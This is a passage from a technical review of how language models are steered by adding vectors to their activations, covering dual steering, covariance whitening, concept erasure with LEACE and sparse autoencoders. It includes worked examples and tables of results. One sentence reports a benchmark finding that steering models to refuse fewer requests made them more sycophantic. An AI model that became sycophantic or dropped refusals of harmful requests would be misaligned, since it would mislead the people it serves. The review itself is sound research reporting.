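Even a consistent difference would not show that the high-variance directions carry grammar, because moving along them changes the token scores more. Adding a vector v to the context embedding changes the score of each token y by v·γ(y), and the variance of these changes over the vocabulary is vᵀΣv. Given the variances reported earlier, a vector of the same length changes the scores about three to five times as much along the top tenth of directions as along the bottom tenth. Vectors added at earlier layers go through more processing before they affect the scores, but some extra disruption is still likely whatever the directions encode. Adding random vectors from the same two groups of eigenvectors would measure that extra disruption.

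The low-variance part of a steering vector may do less damage because it has less effect overall. Acharya and colleagues suggest projecting steering vectors onto low-variance directions to protect fluency, but say they have not tested whether the projected vectors still change the concept as much.

The second test used classifiers trained to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, in 500 English sentences. Each classifier received only the activations' components along the top or the bottom tenth of eigenvectors. The top tenth gave better accuracy in six of eight models, by 1.6 to 5.2 percentage points. On Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy was 62.8% with the top tenth, 57.6% with the bottom tenth and 83.5% with all directions. The bottom tenth gave better accuracy in both Qwen2.5 models. It also did so on Chinese sentences in both models tested, including Qwen3-4B, which had shown the expected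 advantage for the top tenth in English.

These gaps are small, and both groups of directions clearly contain a lot of grammatical information. The concept data also fit the proposal poorly. Only seven of the 27 original concepts are about meaning, and many of the rest are grammatical, such as verb forms and plurals. Yet the seven averaged −0.278 and the full set −0.282, so the other 20 must on average lie about as far towards the low-variance end as the seven do.

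### Language directions under the same inner product

Marinov and colleagues also applied the causal inner product across languages, but instead of trying to map concepts from one language to another, they tested whether the directions between languages are separable from each other. Park and colleagues derived the formula for this setting, so the failed translation test does not contradict the results.

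Marinov and colleagues took word pairs from a bilingual dictionary for four of the languages and from Google Translate for the other four, keeping only single-token words. They first tested whether each direction generalized to pairs that weren't used to estimate it. In Qwen3-4B, the directions generalized well for English–French and German–English, and less well for closely related languages such as Dutch–Swedish.

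Marinov and colleagues' main result is that most directions without a shared language were nearly orthogonal, and the exceptions tended to involve similar languages. The exceptions are more informative, but they could come from the word vectors themselves and appear just as clearly under the ordinary dot product. They also report that the causal inner product reduces the overlap between language directions. This result would be stronger if the reduction were larger for unrelated pairs than for related ones, and if a matched-spectrum control, which has the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors, did not show that difference.

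Spelling may explain some of the exceptions, because related languages share many tokens. The directions involving German also overlapped with the one for capitalisation, presumably because German capitalises its nouns. These overlaps are real properties of the vocabulary, but they reflect how words are written more than what the model does with a language.

Within each family, the four languages formed a tetrahedron roughly at right angles to the direction for the whole family. As with the animal categories, neither the shape nor the right angle is strong evidence about the model. The distances between the corners are more informative, because linguistically closer languages were closer together.

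Marinov and colleagues also added the language vectors to context embeddings at strengths from 0 to 1. For many concepts, the log-odds of the target words moved steadily in the intended direction, though the amount differed between language pairs. This steadiness follows from the algebra, as in Park and colleagues' steering experiment, so it adds little evidence. Marinov and colleagues had limited control over the text the models generated, which they attribute partly to words that span several tokens and to the way each generated word affects the next.

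## How can a model be steered along a direction without changing other concepts?

One way is dual steering, a method from Park and colleagues' *The Information Geometry of Softmax* that adjusts the steering vector to the model's next-token probabilities. The causal inner product corrects every concept direction with one covariance matrix for the whole vocabulary. Dual steering instead weights each token by its probability in the current context, and recalculates the matrix after every small step. Under idealised assumptions, it reaches a given level of the target concept with the least possible change to the rest of the prediction. This guarantee covers only the last layer and one predicted token at a time.

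### Why adding a probe goes wrong

Suppose a logistic-regression probe β measures a concept in a context embedding λ through the product β·λ. What Park and colleagues call Euclidean steering adds a positive multiple of the probe to λ. This always raises the probe's output, because β·(λ + tβ) = β·λ + t‖β‖². But the probe belongs to the word space, since it is multiplied with λ just as an unembedding vector is. Adding it to λ therefore mixes the two spaces, as adding the gender difference did in the toy model with "king" and "queen".

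Suppose the text is "He is my" and only three tokens can follow: "father" at (0, 0), "mother" at (1, 0) and "friend" at (2, 1). Their probabilities are 80%, 10% and 10%, so λ is about (−2.08, 2.08). The log-odds of "mother" over "father" equal the first coordinate of λ, so β = (1, 0) is a perfect probe for gender. Adding 2β to λ raises the score of "mother" by 2, but it also raises that of "friend" by 4. The probabilities become 11%, 11% and 78%. "Mother" is now almost as likely as "father", but only because most of the probability of "father" moved to "friend", which has no gender.

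### Steering in the dual coordinate

Park and colleagues describe the same prediction with a second vector, the dual coordinate:

φ(λ) = E[γ | λ] = Σ P(y | λ) γ(y)

This is the average unembedding vector, with each token weighted by its current probability. In the example, it is 0.8 × (0, 0) + 0.1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (2, 1) = (0.3, 0.1). The dual coordinate belongs to the word space, so we can add the probe to it without mixing spaces. Dual steering does this and then looks for the context embedding that produces the new average:

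φ(λₜ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ

Only "friend" has a nonzero second coordinate, so the second coordinate of φ is the probability of "friend". Adding a multiple of (1, 0) to φ therefore leaves that probability unchanged. With t ≈ 0.33, "mother" reaches the same odds against "father" as with plain addition, but the probabilities are now 47% for "father", 43% for "mother" and 10% for "friend". In the original space, λ has moved by (2, −3.46). The first coordinate changes by the same amount as with plain addition, and the change in the second cancels most of the resulting boost to "friend".

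Blending two contexts also gives different results in the two coordinates. Park and colleagues show this with MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches captions to images. Halfway between the context embeddings of "a black dog" and "a white dog", an image of a black-and-white dog becomes much more likely than under either caption. Halfway between the dual coordinates, the probability is spread over images that suit one caption or the other. Blending context embeddings along a straight line thus favours outputs that fit both contexts, while doing the same with dual coordinates behaves like averaging the two predictions.

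### What the theorem guarantees

Park and colleagues define an off-target change by merging each counterfactual pair into one item. "Father" and "mother" become "parent", while "friend" stays the same. The off-target distribution in the example is therefore 90% "parent" and 10% "friend". Ideal steering changes the split between "father" and "mother" without changing this distribution.

The change in a model's prediction is measured with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)], which is zero if the two distributions are the same and grows as they differ more. By the theorem, dual steering finds the context embedding whose prediction is closest to the original among all those with the same probe reading, β·λ = c, if a closest one exists.

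The proof uses A(λ) = log Σ exp(λ·γ(y)), the logarithm of the softmax denominator. Its gradient is φ(λ), and

KL(P_λ₀‖P_λ) = A(λ) − A(λ₀) − φ(λ₀)·(λ − λ₀).

The gradient of this expression with respect to λ is φ(λ) − φ(λ₀). At the closest point, moving within the plane β·λ = c can't reduce the divergence, so the gradient must be perpendicular to the plane. The perpendicular direction is β, so φ(λ) − φ(λ₀) is a multiple of β, as in the formula for dual steering.

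So far, this minimises the change in the whole prediction, including the intended change. To isolate the off-target part, Park and colleagues split the divergence:

KL(P_λ₀‖P_λ) = m × KL(concept) + KL(off-target)

Here m is the total probability of all the paired tokens before steering. The probe reading fixes the concept's probability, and m depends only on the starting point, so the first term is the same everywhere on the plane. Minimising the total therefore minimises the off-target term. In the example, the first term is 0.28 for both methods, while the off-target term is 1.06 for plain addition and zero for dual steering.

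The second step needs two assumptions. The probe must give the exact probability of the concept for every context embedding, including ones that no text produces. The concept must also have the same odds in every pair, so if "mother" is as likely as "father", then "aunt" must be as likely as "uncle". The example meets both assumptions, but real models don't meet them exactly. In Park and colleagues' experiments, dual steering usually gave the concept a lower probability than natural contexts with the same probe reading did, which violates the first assumption.

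Plain addition is also optimal, but for the divergence in the opposite order, KL(P_λ‖P_λ₀), and a probe that reads the dual coordinate. This objective weights the concept term by the probability of the paired tokens after steering. Moving probability away from the pairs reduces that weight, so the objective rewards leakage to words like "friend".

### The algorithm

A dual coordinate is an average of unembedding vectors, so it must lie in the region they enclose, which is a triangle in the example. From (0.3, 0.1), one can add at most 0.8 × (1, 0), which moves all the probability of "father" to "mother". In a real model, the boundary of this region is hard to compute, so Park and colleagues take small steps in λ.

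If λ changes by a small amount Δ, then φ changes by about Cov[γ | λ]Δ, where Cov[γ | λ] is the covariance of the unembedding vectors, weighted by the current probabilities. To move φ along the probe, one has to undo this multiplication. The algorithm repeats three operations:

1. Compute the token probabilities and Cov[γ | λ].
2. Solve (Cov[γ | λ] + αI)v = β for v.
3. Replace λ with λ + ηv/‖v‖, where η is a small step size.

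If we ignore α for now, the starting covariance in the example is [[0.41, 0.17], [0.17, 0.09]], so the first step goes along (1, −1.89). When "mother" is almost as likely as "father", the direction is (1, −1.52). The path through λ-space is therefore curved, and no single steering vector is right for all of it.

The term αI is needed when the model gives almost all the probability to a few tokens. Suppose only "father" and "uncle" are likely. These tokens don't vary in gender, so Cov[γ | λ] has no variance along the gender probe, and the equation without α has no solution. With α, a probe that lies entirely in directions without variance gives v = β/α, so the step is the same as plain addition. Such steps make female words more likely until the likely tokens vary in gender, and the correction then takes effect.

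As a result, the early steps can change other concepts. If "father" starts at 99.8% and the other two tokens at 0.1% each, the exact direction is about (1, −2), which raises the score of "mother" but not of "friend". With α = 0.005, the value Park and colleagues used, the direction is about (1, −0.33), and "friend" gains faster than "mother". Their measurements on real models fit this pattern, because the change in φ was poorly aligned with the probe at first and became better aligned over the next steps.

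The regularisation also makes the result depend on the coordinates again. Without α, changing the coordinates of words and contexts as in the toy model changes the step to match, so the predictions stay the same. But the identity matrix I has a different effect in each set of coordinates. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested this for a similar step at earlier layers. He recovered the original direction almost exactly when he transformed the regularisation matrix along with the coordinates, but the direction changed substantially when he reset the matrix to the identity.

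Recalculating the covariance over all 262,000 tokens in Gemma-3-4B's vocabulary at every step would be slow, so Park and colleagues use only the 20,000 most likely tokens, which barely changes the matrix. They then solve the equation approximately with about 20 rounds of matrix–vector multiplication.

### One whitening for each context

Dual steering and the causal inner product use the same formula with different covariance matrices. If λ = 0, every token has a score of zero, so the softmax is uniform and Cov[γ | λ] is the ordinary covariance of the vocabulary, Cov(γ). Without regularisation, the first step then goes along Cov(γ)⁻¹β, which is the steering vector from the causal inner product with the probe as the word direction. Whitening the unembedding matrix is therefore the right correction when the model assigns every token the same probability. Dual steering uses a different whitening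 for each context instead of this global one.

In the example, the covariance of the three tokens gives the direction (1, −1.5). The table compares four ways to reach the same odds of "mother" against "father".

| Method | Change to λ | father | mother | friend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | (0, 0) | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| Plain addition | (2, 0) | 11% | 11% | 78% |
| Whole-vocabulary whitening | (2, −3) | 44% | 41% | 15% |
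| Fixed log-odds of "friend" over "father" | (2, −4) | 49% | 45% | 6% |
| Dual steering | (2, −3.46) | 47% | 43% | 10% |

Whitening removes most of the leakage here because the vocabulary contains only the three relevant tokens. In a real vocabulary, nearly all tokens are irrelevant to any one context, so the covariance over the whole vocabulary can poorly describe the few likely tokens.

The fourth row shows why Park and colleagues no longer judge steering by log-odds, the test they used in their earlier experiment with "king" and "queen". Steering here makes "father" less likely, so holding the log-odds of "friend" over "father" fixed lowers "friend" from 10% to 6%. Dual steering keeps "friend" at 10%, so its log-odds over "father" rise.

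Plain addition can also pass a log-odds test while changing probabilities a lot. It doesn't affect the score of any token whose first coordinate is zero. If "dad" were such a token and had a small probability, its log-odds against "father" would stay the same while both words became about seven times less likely. The same change in log-odds can also produce very different changes in probability. Increasing a token's log-odds against every other token by 2 raises its probability from 50% to 88%, or from one in a million to about seven in a million.

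Using a separate covariance for each context requires computing it again for every prompt. Picozzi tested a compromise on four small models. For each objective, such as preferring true answers, he learned one steering vector from four prompts and used a matrix averaged over four other prompts, the reference prompts, to limit side effects. This is the same kind of matrix as in dual steering, carried back to an earlier layer. In all 24 settings, the vector had the intended effect on average across eight new prompts. At the same strength, it changed predictions on continuations of the reference prompts three to six times less than a vector computed without the matrix. Because the matrix was computed from those same reference prompts, the reduction could be smaller on unrelated text.

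### The tests on Gemma and MetaCLIP

Park and colleagues compared dual steering with plain addition at the last layer of two models, Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2. For Gemma, they used contexts from web pages in which the three most likely tokens belonged to counterfactual pairs and had a total probability of at least 70%. The concepts were changes of verb form, such as "maintain" to "maintains", and changes from English to French. In MetaCLIP-2, a caption determines a probability for each image in a fixed collection, and the images' vectors serve as unembedding vectors. The concepts for this model included yellow to green for coloured shapes, and dog to cat or carrot to broccoli for photographs.

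They measured off-target change in three ways and compared the methods at the same probability of the target concept. The last two columns show the measures applied to the example with "father" and "mother".

| Measure | What it detects | Plain addition | Dual steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total probability of the paired tokens | Leakage to or from unrelated tokens | 90% → 22% | 90% → 90% |
| KL divergence between off-target distributions | Any change in their probabilities | 1.06 | 0 |
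| Weighted change in 1/rank | A change in which items are most likely | 0.5 | 0 |

The rank measure weights the change in 1/rank for every off-target item by the item's original probability. Falling from first place to second changes 1/rank by 0.5, while falling from tenth to eleventh changes it by only 0.009. The measure is useful because the order of likely tokens can change even when the KL divergence is small.

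Dual steering did better on all three measures in the main tests, which covered English to French, yellow to green and carrot to broccoli. Park and colleagues also steered towards third-person verbs after the context "Author gives an insight into what it costs US taxpayers to build ...". Plain addition made the unrelated word "to" much more likely along the way, while dual steering moved probability from "maintain" and "operate" to "maintains" and "operates". When they steered MetaCLIP-2 from cat to dog with the caption "a photo of one cat", plain addition temporarily made an image with both animals the top result.

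These tests support the theorem's main prediction, but Park and colleagues compared dual steering only with plain addition. They did not compare it with their own earlier formula, Cov(γ)⁻¹β, which is the comparison that matters most for whitening. It is therefore unclear from these results how much of the improvement comes from adapting to the context and how much from using any sensible covariance. The tests also measure only the next token, in contexts where the model is already choosing mainly among paired words.

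### When plain addition does as well

Plain addition causes little off-target change if the total probability of the paired tokens stays constant. This happens, for example, if the model gives nearly all its probability to paired tokens and the steering vector raises their scores more than those of unrelated tokens. In the example, plain addition caused off-target change because "friend" was at (2, 1), which gave it a larger boost than "mother". If "friend" were at (0, 1), with the same starting probabilities, plain addition would lower its probability only from 10% to 6%.

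The effect of steering also depends on which vector is used. Park and colleagues tried the difference between mean context embeddings and the difference between mean dual coordinates, both computed from contexts that predict words with and without the concept. With the difference of context embeddings, plain addition often kept the total probability of the pairs steady, and its off-target KL divergence was low for several concepts.

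The distinction between filters and patterns helps explain this result. A difference of mean context embeddings is a pattern and already belongs to the space of λ, so adding it doesn't mix the two spaces. A difference of mean dual coordinates belongs to the word space and needs converting before it is added. Most steering adds a difference of mean activations, so it may change other concepts less than the comparison with an added probe suggests. Park and colleagues still recommend dual steering, because plain addition changed the ranking of off-target tokens more, even where its KL divergence was low.

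### Limiting change while pursuing a reward

Sometimes there is no probe for the desired change, only a score for finished answers, such as the share of tests that a program passes. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use the same covariance matrix for this case. They add a separate vector uₜ to the context embedding at each position t of the answer, and adjust these vectors to maximise

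expected reward − (c/2) Σ uₜᵀFₜuₜ

where c sets the strength of the penalty. The matrix Fₜ is the average of Cov[γ | λ] at position t over several answers that the model writes without steering. The quantity uₜᵀFₜuₜ is therefore the average variance of the changes in token scores, weighted by the original probabilities. Half of it approximates the KL divergence for a small uₜ. A vector that raises every score equally costs nothing, because it doesn't change the softmax.

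This approach also accounts for the rest of the answer. Changing one token changes the text the model continues from, so a small early change can alter everything after it. Entesari and colleagues prove that the gradient of their penalty matches the gradient of the KL divergence for the whole answer, up to errors that shrink with the square of the steering vectors' length. The result doesn't cover large interventions.

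They tested the method on 100 prompts from a set of human preference data, using a model with 1.2 billion parameters.

| Method | Best reward | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| Steering with the covariance penalty | 9.60 | 47.5 |
| Steering without a penalty | 9.31 | 162.2 |
| Steering with a penalty on squared length | 8.39 | 0.92 |
| Best of 256 answers without steering | 8.89 | – |

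The covariance penalty reduced the KL divergence by about 70% compared with steering without a penalty, while the vectors were only about 28% shorter. If the divergence grows with the square of the length, the shorter vectors explain a reduction of roughly half. The rest presumably comes from choosing directions that affect the prediction less. The penalty on length kept the model closest to its original predictions, but it gave a lower reward than picking the best unsteered answer. That penalty may have been too strong, so a fairer test would adjust its strength until both methods reached the same reward. Across seven combinations of model and task, the covariance penalty gave the highest average reward in six, though in one of those it tied with picking the best unsteered answer.

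*FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the covariance in dual steering to intermediate layers by accounting for how the later layers transform an added vector.

### Curved paths through natural activations

Other methods derive the path from the model's activations on ordinary text. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They averaged the activations for each answer and fitted a smooth curve through the averages. To steer from Tuesday to Friday, they moved the activation along this curve, and the probability passed through Wednesday and Thursday in order. Moving the activation in a straight line made the probability jump between days that aren't neighbours and sometimes gave unrelated tokens more probability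 than any day.

They also fitted a curve to the model's natural predictions and measured how far the steered predictions strayed from it. For weekdays, the total deviation was 0.34 when steering along the curved path and 0.93 along the straight line. For ages, it was 5.21 and 13.49. On average over four tasks, the curved path stayed 2.8 times closer to natural predictions.

The ideal path under this measure differs from the ideal path for dual steering. If the aim is to replace Tuesday with Friday and leave all other days alone, any probability the model puts on Wednesday along the way is an off-target change. A straight line between the dual coordinates would pass close to a mixture of Tuesday and Friday, which the model rarely predicts without steering. A curved path is better if the concept is a scale with meaningful intermediate values, and dual steering is better if the concept has two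 values and everything else should stay the same.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) give a case where the intermediate values clearly matter. They showed Llama-3.2-1B long lists of numbers drawn from a bell curve, and the model learned to predict numbers with about the same mean and spread. They tried to move the mean of its predictions from 300 to 500 by adding half the difference between the average last-layer vectors for means of 300 and 700, but this also made the predictions much more spread out. Following a curve through the average vectors for the means in between kept the spread close to its original value. Adding the difference between two probes also changed the spread, but moving gradually through a series of probes kept it stable for means between 300 and 500.

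Fitting such a curve requires labelled examples for many values of the concept, in a known order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) removes the need for labelled averages by learning the geometry of the activations with an autoencoder. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) applies a nonlinear form of principal component analysis and steers in the resulting space, which worked better than steering along an ordinary principal component, especially where the activations were strongly curved.

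### Side effects in whole answers

A steering method can preserve next-token probabilities and still change how a model behaves over a whole answer, so several recent benchmarks score whole answers. *SteeringSafety* (2025) found that making models refuse fewer requests also worsened social behaviours such as sycophancy, while steering hardly affected their reasoning.

Ong and colleagues, who found across 67 behaviours that cosines predict side effects poorly, also found that about 64% of the variance in these effects came from a single pattern, in which steering made answers either more elaborate or more terse. Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale, compared with 0.20 to 0.25 for a typical significant side effect, so most of these effects don't come from disturbing the activations in general. Before steering, they could also predict whether a large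 side effect would strengthen or weaken a behaviour in 68 to 78% of cases. To do this, they learned from ordinary text how a change at one layer carries over to a later one, then applied a probe for each behaviour at the later layer.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison, covering 23 methods on two Gemma-2 models. It measured how clearly the answers expressed a concept, as well as side effects on fluency, knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to harmful requests. For most methods, stronger steering increased both the intended effect and the side effects. No method that changes activations expressed the concept more clearly than a well-written prompt without also causing more side effects overall. In the 9-billion-parameter model, for example, one method raised the concept score by 1.30 points on a scale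 from 0 to 2, but worsened the side-effect measures by an average of 0.12 on a normalised scale. The comparison did not include dual steering, so it remains unknown how that method's advantage on single tokens would carry over to whole answers.

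## Does whitening help in the middle layers?

Whitening helps researchers remove a concept in the middle layers, and it can help sparse autoencoders learn features that match concepts. There is little evidence that it improves steering vectors there. These methods use a different matrix for whitening, the covariance of the model's activations on texts that the researcher chooses.

### Why the theory stops at the last layer

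Lee and colleagues cite studies of sentiment and toxicity in which both probing and steering worked best in the middle layers and became less effective towards the end of the network.

The theory doesn't cover these layers, because a vector added there still has to pass through nonlinear ones. If such a vector v is small, the change in the score of token y is about

(Jv)·γ(y) = v·(Jᵀγ(y))

where J is the matrix of derivatives of the context embedding with respect to the hidden activation. J depends on the text, so a token no longer has one fixed vector at that layer. The counterpart of Cov(γ) would be JᵀCov(γ)J, which is different in every context. FishBack, the extension of Park and colleagues' dual steering to hidden layers, uses a matrix of this kind.

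Activation covariance is easier to compute, but it measures how much activations vary between texts, not how much changing an activation affects the output. It also depends on which texts are used. If all the messages in the sentiment example had nearly the same length, the length coordinate would have little variance, and whitening would magnify that coordinate.

One choice matters less than it seems. A researcher can compute the covariance within the two groups, Σ, or over all the examples together. With δ as the mean difference and p as one group's share of the examples, the second matrix is

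Σ_all = Σ + p(1 − p)δδᵀ.

The extra term affects only the length of the discriminant vector, so Σ⁻¹δ and Σ_all⁻¹δ point the same way.

### True and false statements

Marks and Tegmark (2023) made an influential comparison of mean differences with other probes in *The Geometry of Truth*. They studied how LLaMA-2 models represent simple statements such as "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine". They copied activations from a true statement into a false one and found that the activations at the end of a statement influence whether the model then labels it TRUE or FALSE. They computed δ from those activations and used it in two probes, one with the score δ·x and one with the covariance-corrected score δᵀΣ⁻¹x.

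They used the corrected probe only on new statements from the dataset that supplied Σ, and the plain mean-difference probe on all other datasets. On the other datasets, the plain probe was about as accurate as logistic regression in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, and less accurate in the 7-billion-parameter model.

Marks and Tegmark then added each direction to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, or subtracted it from those of true ones, and measured how far the model's answer moved towards the opposite label. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as true ones, or the reverse. The logistic regression direction can serve as a rough substitute for Σ⁻¹δ, which they did not steer with. They prove that the two directions are the same if both groups are Gaussian with the same covariance and the data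 are unlimited. Each cell below shows the effect from false to true, then from true to false.

| Statements used to find the direction | 13B, logistic regression | 13B, mean difference | 70B, logistic regression | 70B, mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13, 0.19 | 0.77, 0.90 | 0.55, 0.99 | 0.58, 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33, 0.52 | 0.85, 0.97 | 0.61, 1.00 | 0.81, 0.95 |
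| "Larger than" | 0.28, 0.27 | 0.71, 0.79 | 0.61, 0.96 | 0.67, 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07, 0.13 | 0.26, 0.53 | 0.54, 1.02 | 0.66, 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05, 0.08 | 0.70, 0.54 | 0.18, 0.46 | 0.68, 0.27 |

Leaving out the last row, Marks and Tegmark count the mean difference as the more effective direction in seven of eight conditions. The gap is large in the 13B model and mostly small in the 70B model.

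Part of the gap may come from how they set the vectors' lengths. They scaled each vector so that adding it to the average false statement gave the same probe reading as the average true statement. Under this rule, the mean-difference vector is δ itself, while the vector for a probe with weights w is the part of δ that lies along w, which is shorter unless the two directions coincide. In the sentiment example, the rule would scale the discriminant direction to (0.61, −0.49), which raises sentiment by 0.61, compared with 1 for the mean difference. Testing each direction at several strengths would show how much of the gap is due to length.

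The test also can't fully distinguish a direction for truth from one for plausibility. The last row of the table uses likely and unlikely texts that were not factual statements, yet their mean difference changed the 13B model's answers about as much as some of the truth directions did. For the statements about Spanish words, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with how probable the text was under the 70B model.

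Later work mostly supports using the mean difference. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) calls it the most widely used way to compute steering vectors. It also describes a variant that gives more weight to texts for which the model's output clearly favours one of the two concepts, and reports that the resulting vectors correlate better with the target concept. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which adding one vector turns every negative example into its positive counterpart. The mean difference recovers this vector, while other methods often do not. But this case assumes that the pairs differ only in the concept, which removes the main weakness of the mean difference.

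In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) studied why a truth direction would exist. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. The model first memorised individual facts and later learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict what came next. This explains how such a direction can arise, but not which formula estimates it best.

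### Erasing a concept

Whitening has a firmer justification when the aim is to remove a concept, for example to stop a classifier from using gender when it reads biographies. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived this formula:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

Here x is an activation, E[x] is the mean activation, W = Σ^(−1/2) is the whitening matrix computed from all the examples, and W⁺ reverses the whitening. P is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that are correlated with the concept:

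P = (WΣ_xz)(WΣ_xz)⁺

The matrix Σ_xz contains the covariance of each coordinate of x with each concept label z. The symbol ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, which exists even for matrices that have no ordinary inverse. The formula centres and whitens the activation, keeps only the part correlated with the concept, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result from x.

For a concept with two values, the columns of Σ_xz are multiples of δ, and the formula becomes

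r(x) = x − δ × [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − E[x])] / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ).

The fraction uses the discriminant direction, a filter, to estimate how much of the concept is present. The formula then subtracts that multiple of the mean difference δ, which is a pattern. Whitening therefore affects how far each activation moves, but the movement is always along δ.

In the sentiment example, suppose a message differs from the average by a in the first coordinate and b in length. With groups of equal size, the fraction equals a − 0.8b, so LEACE changes (a, b) to (0.8b, b). It keeps the part of the first coordinate that can be predicted from length, whereas an ordinary projection would set the first coordinate to zero. Both methods remove the difference between the groups' means, but the average squared change is 0.61 with LEACE and 1.25 with the ordinary projection.

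Belrose and colleagues prove that linear classifiers can do no better than giving the same answer every time if and only if all the groups have the same mean. If the loss is convex, a classifier's average loss on a group is at least the loss it would get by giving every member of the group its average prediction for that group. When the classifier is linear and the group means are equal, this average prediction is the same for every group, so giving it every time would do at least as well as the classifier.

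They also prove that, for every inner product, no other affine transformation with this guarantee makes a smaller average squared change. Researchers therefore don't have to choose an inner product to identify the smallest edit, whereas the angles between concept directions depend on that choice.

The guarantee has limits:

- It doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. If one group's values are all 0 and the other's are evenly split between −1 and 1, the means are equal but squaring the values separates the groups. The later layers of a language model are nonlinear and could use such a difference.
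- It applies to the data as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) contrasts this with a guarantee within each group of a task, such as each profession. Suppose women score 1 higher than men among nurses and 1 lower among surgeons. With equal numbers in all four groups, the overall means match, but a linear classifier can still detect gender among nurses.
- It doesn't prevent accurate ranking, as the same paper notes. If one group always scores 0 and the other scores 1 in 90% of cases and −9 in the rest, both have a mean of 0, but a member of the second group outranks a member of the first 90% of the time.

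In a test on short biographies, Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's last hidden layer. Logistic regression could then predict gender no better than chance, while accuracy in predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier predicted their profession correctly fell from 0.198 to 0.084, but it rose to 0.158 when the researchers retrained the profession classifier on the edited vectors.

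They also erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of seven language models. They fitted the edits in layer order because each edit changes the activations at the next layer. They compared this with SAL, a similar method that does not correct for correlations between features. The table shows prediction loss in bits per byte for four of the models (lower is better).

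| Model | No erasure | Random directions erased | LEACE | SAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 |

LEACE did less damage than SAL in all seven models. This is good evidence that covariance correction makes erasure in hidden layers more precise, although SAL also lacks LEACE's correction for the mean. Both methods removed more than grammar from Pythia 12B. Predicting tokens from their frequency alone would give a loss of 2.66 on the same data. A model that had lost only parts of speech should do at least that well, but Pythia 12B did worse after either method.

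### Whitening the inputs of sparse autoencoders

When researchers trained an autoencoder on unembedding vectors, whitening made its features intelligible. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2025) directly compared autoencoders trained with and without whitening on activations from the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They whitened each activation before encoding it and undid the whitening before measuring the reconstruction error.

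They tested ReLU autoencoders, which penalise large feature values as in the formula given earlier, and Top-K autoencoders, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features.

| Measure | ReLU, plain | ReLU, whitened | Top-K, plain | Top-K, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Preserved next-token prediction | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
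| Accuracy of probes using one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Removing an unwanted correlation | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Changing one class without others | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

The last two rows report tests of disentanglement. In the first test, researchers delete features for a confounding variable, such as gender when the task is to predict profession. In the second, they delete features for one class and check whether classifiers for the other classes still work.

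In both designs, whitening slightly worsened reconstruction and improved the one-feature probes. Disentanglement improved only in the ReLU design, where the score rose by 372% from a very low starting point but stayed below that of the plain Top-K autoencoder. The ReLU design's penalty also depends on the scale of the features, so the same penalty setting may leave a different number of features active after whitening. Top-K autoencoders avoid this problem, and their disentanglement scores did not change significantly.

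Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening gives more weight to meaningful low-variance directions, but also to noisy ones, which could explain the poorer reconstruction.

In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained all their autoencoders on whitened activations from layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Their method, BeFOND, refines its estimate of the active features over several steps instead of computing them in one pass. They tested whether it could change one attribute of an entity and leave the others alone. With about 524,000 features, BeFOND scored 0.827, compared with 0.748 for the best one-pass autoencoder they trained. An existing autoencoder with its original preprocessing scored 0.756, but it had a different design and was trained on 160 times as much data. These results show that whitened inputs can work well, but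 they don't isolate the effect of whitening.

### Steering hidden layers

Benchmarks of hidden-layer steering mostly leave out whitening. Yang and colleagues tested 23 methods, including a plain mean difference and a linear probe, but not a mean difference multiplied by an inverse covariance matrix. Methods that learn an intervention tended to balance intended effects and side effects better than methods that compute a direction without training. When prompts were in Chinese, Korean, Italian or Spanish instead of English, steering often kept its intended effect, but answers became less relevant and less fluent. A covariance matrix estimated from English text might also transfer poorly to those languages.

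Ong and colleagues used whitening to predict the side effects of steering, but they steered with plain mean differences. For each steered behaviour, they compared the predicted ranking of side effects with the measured one. The table shows the average rank correlation.

| Prediction method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cosine | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
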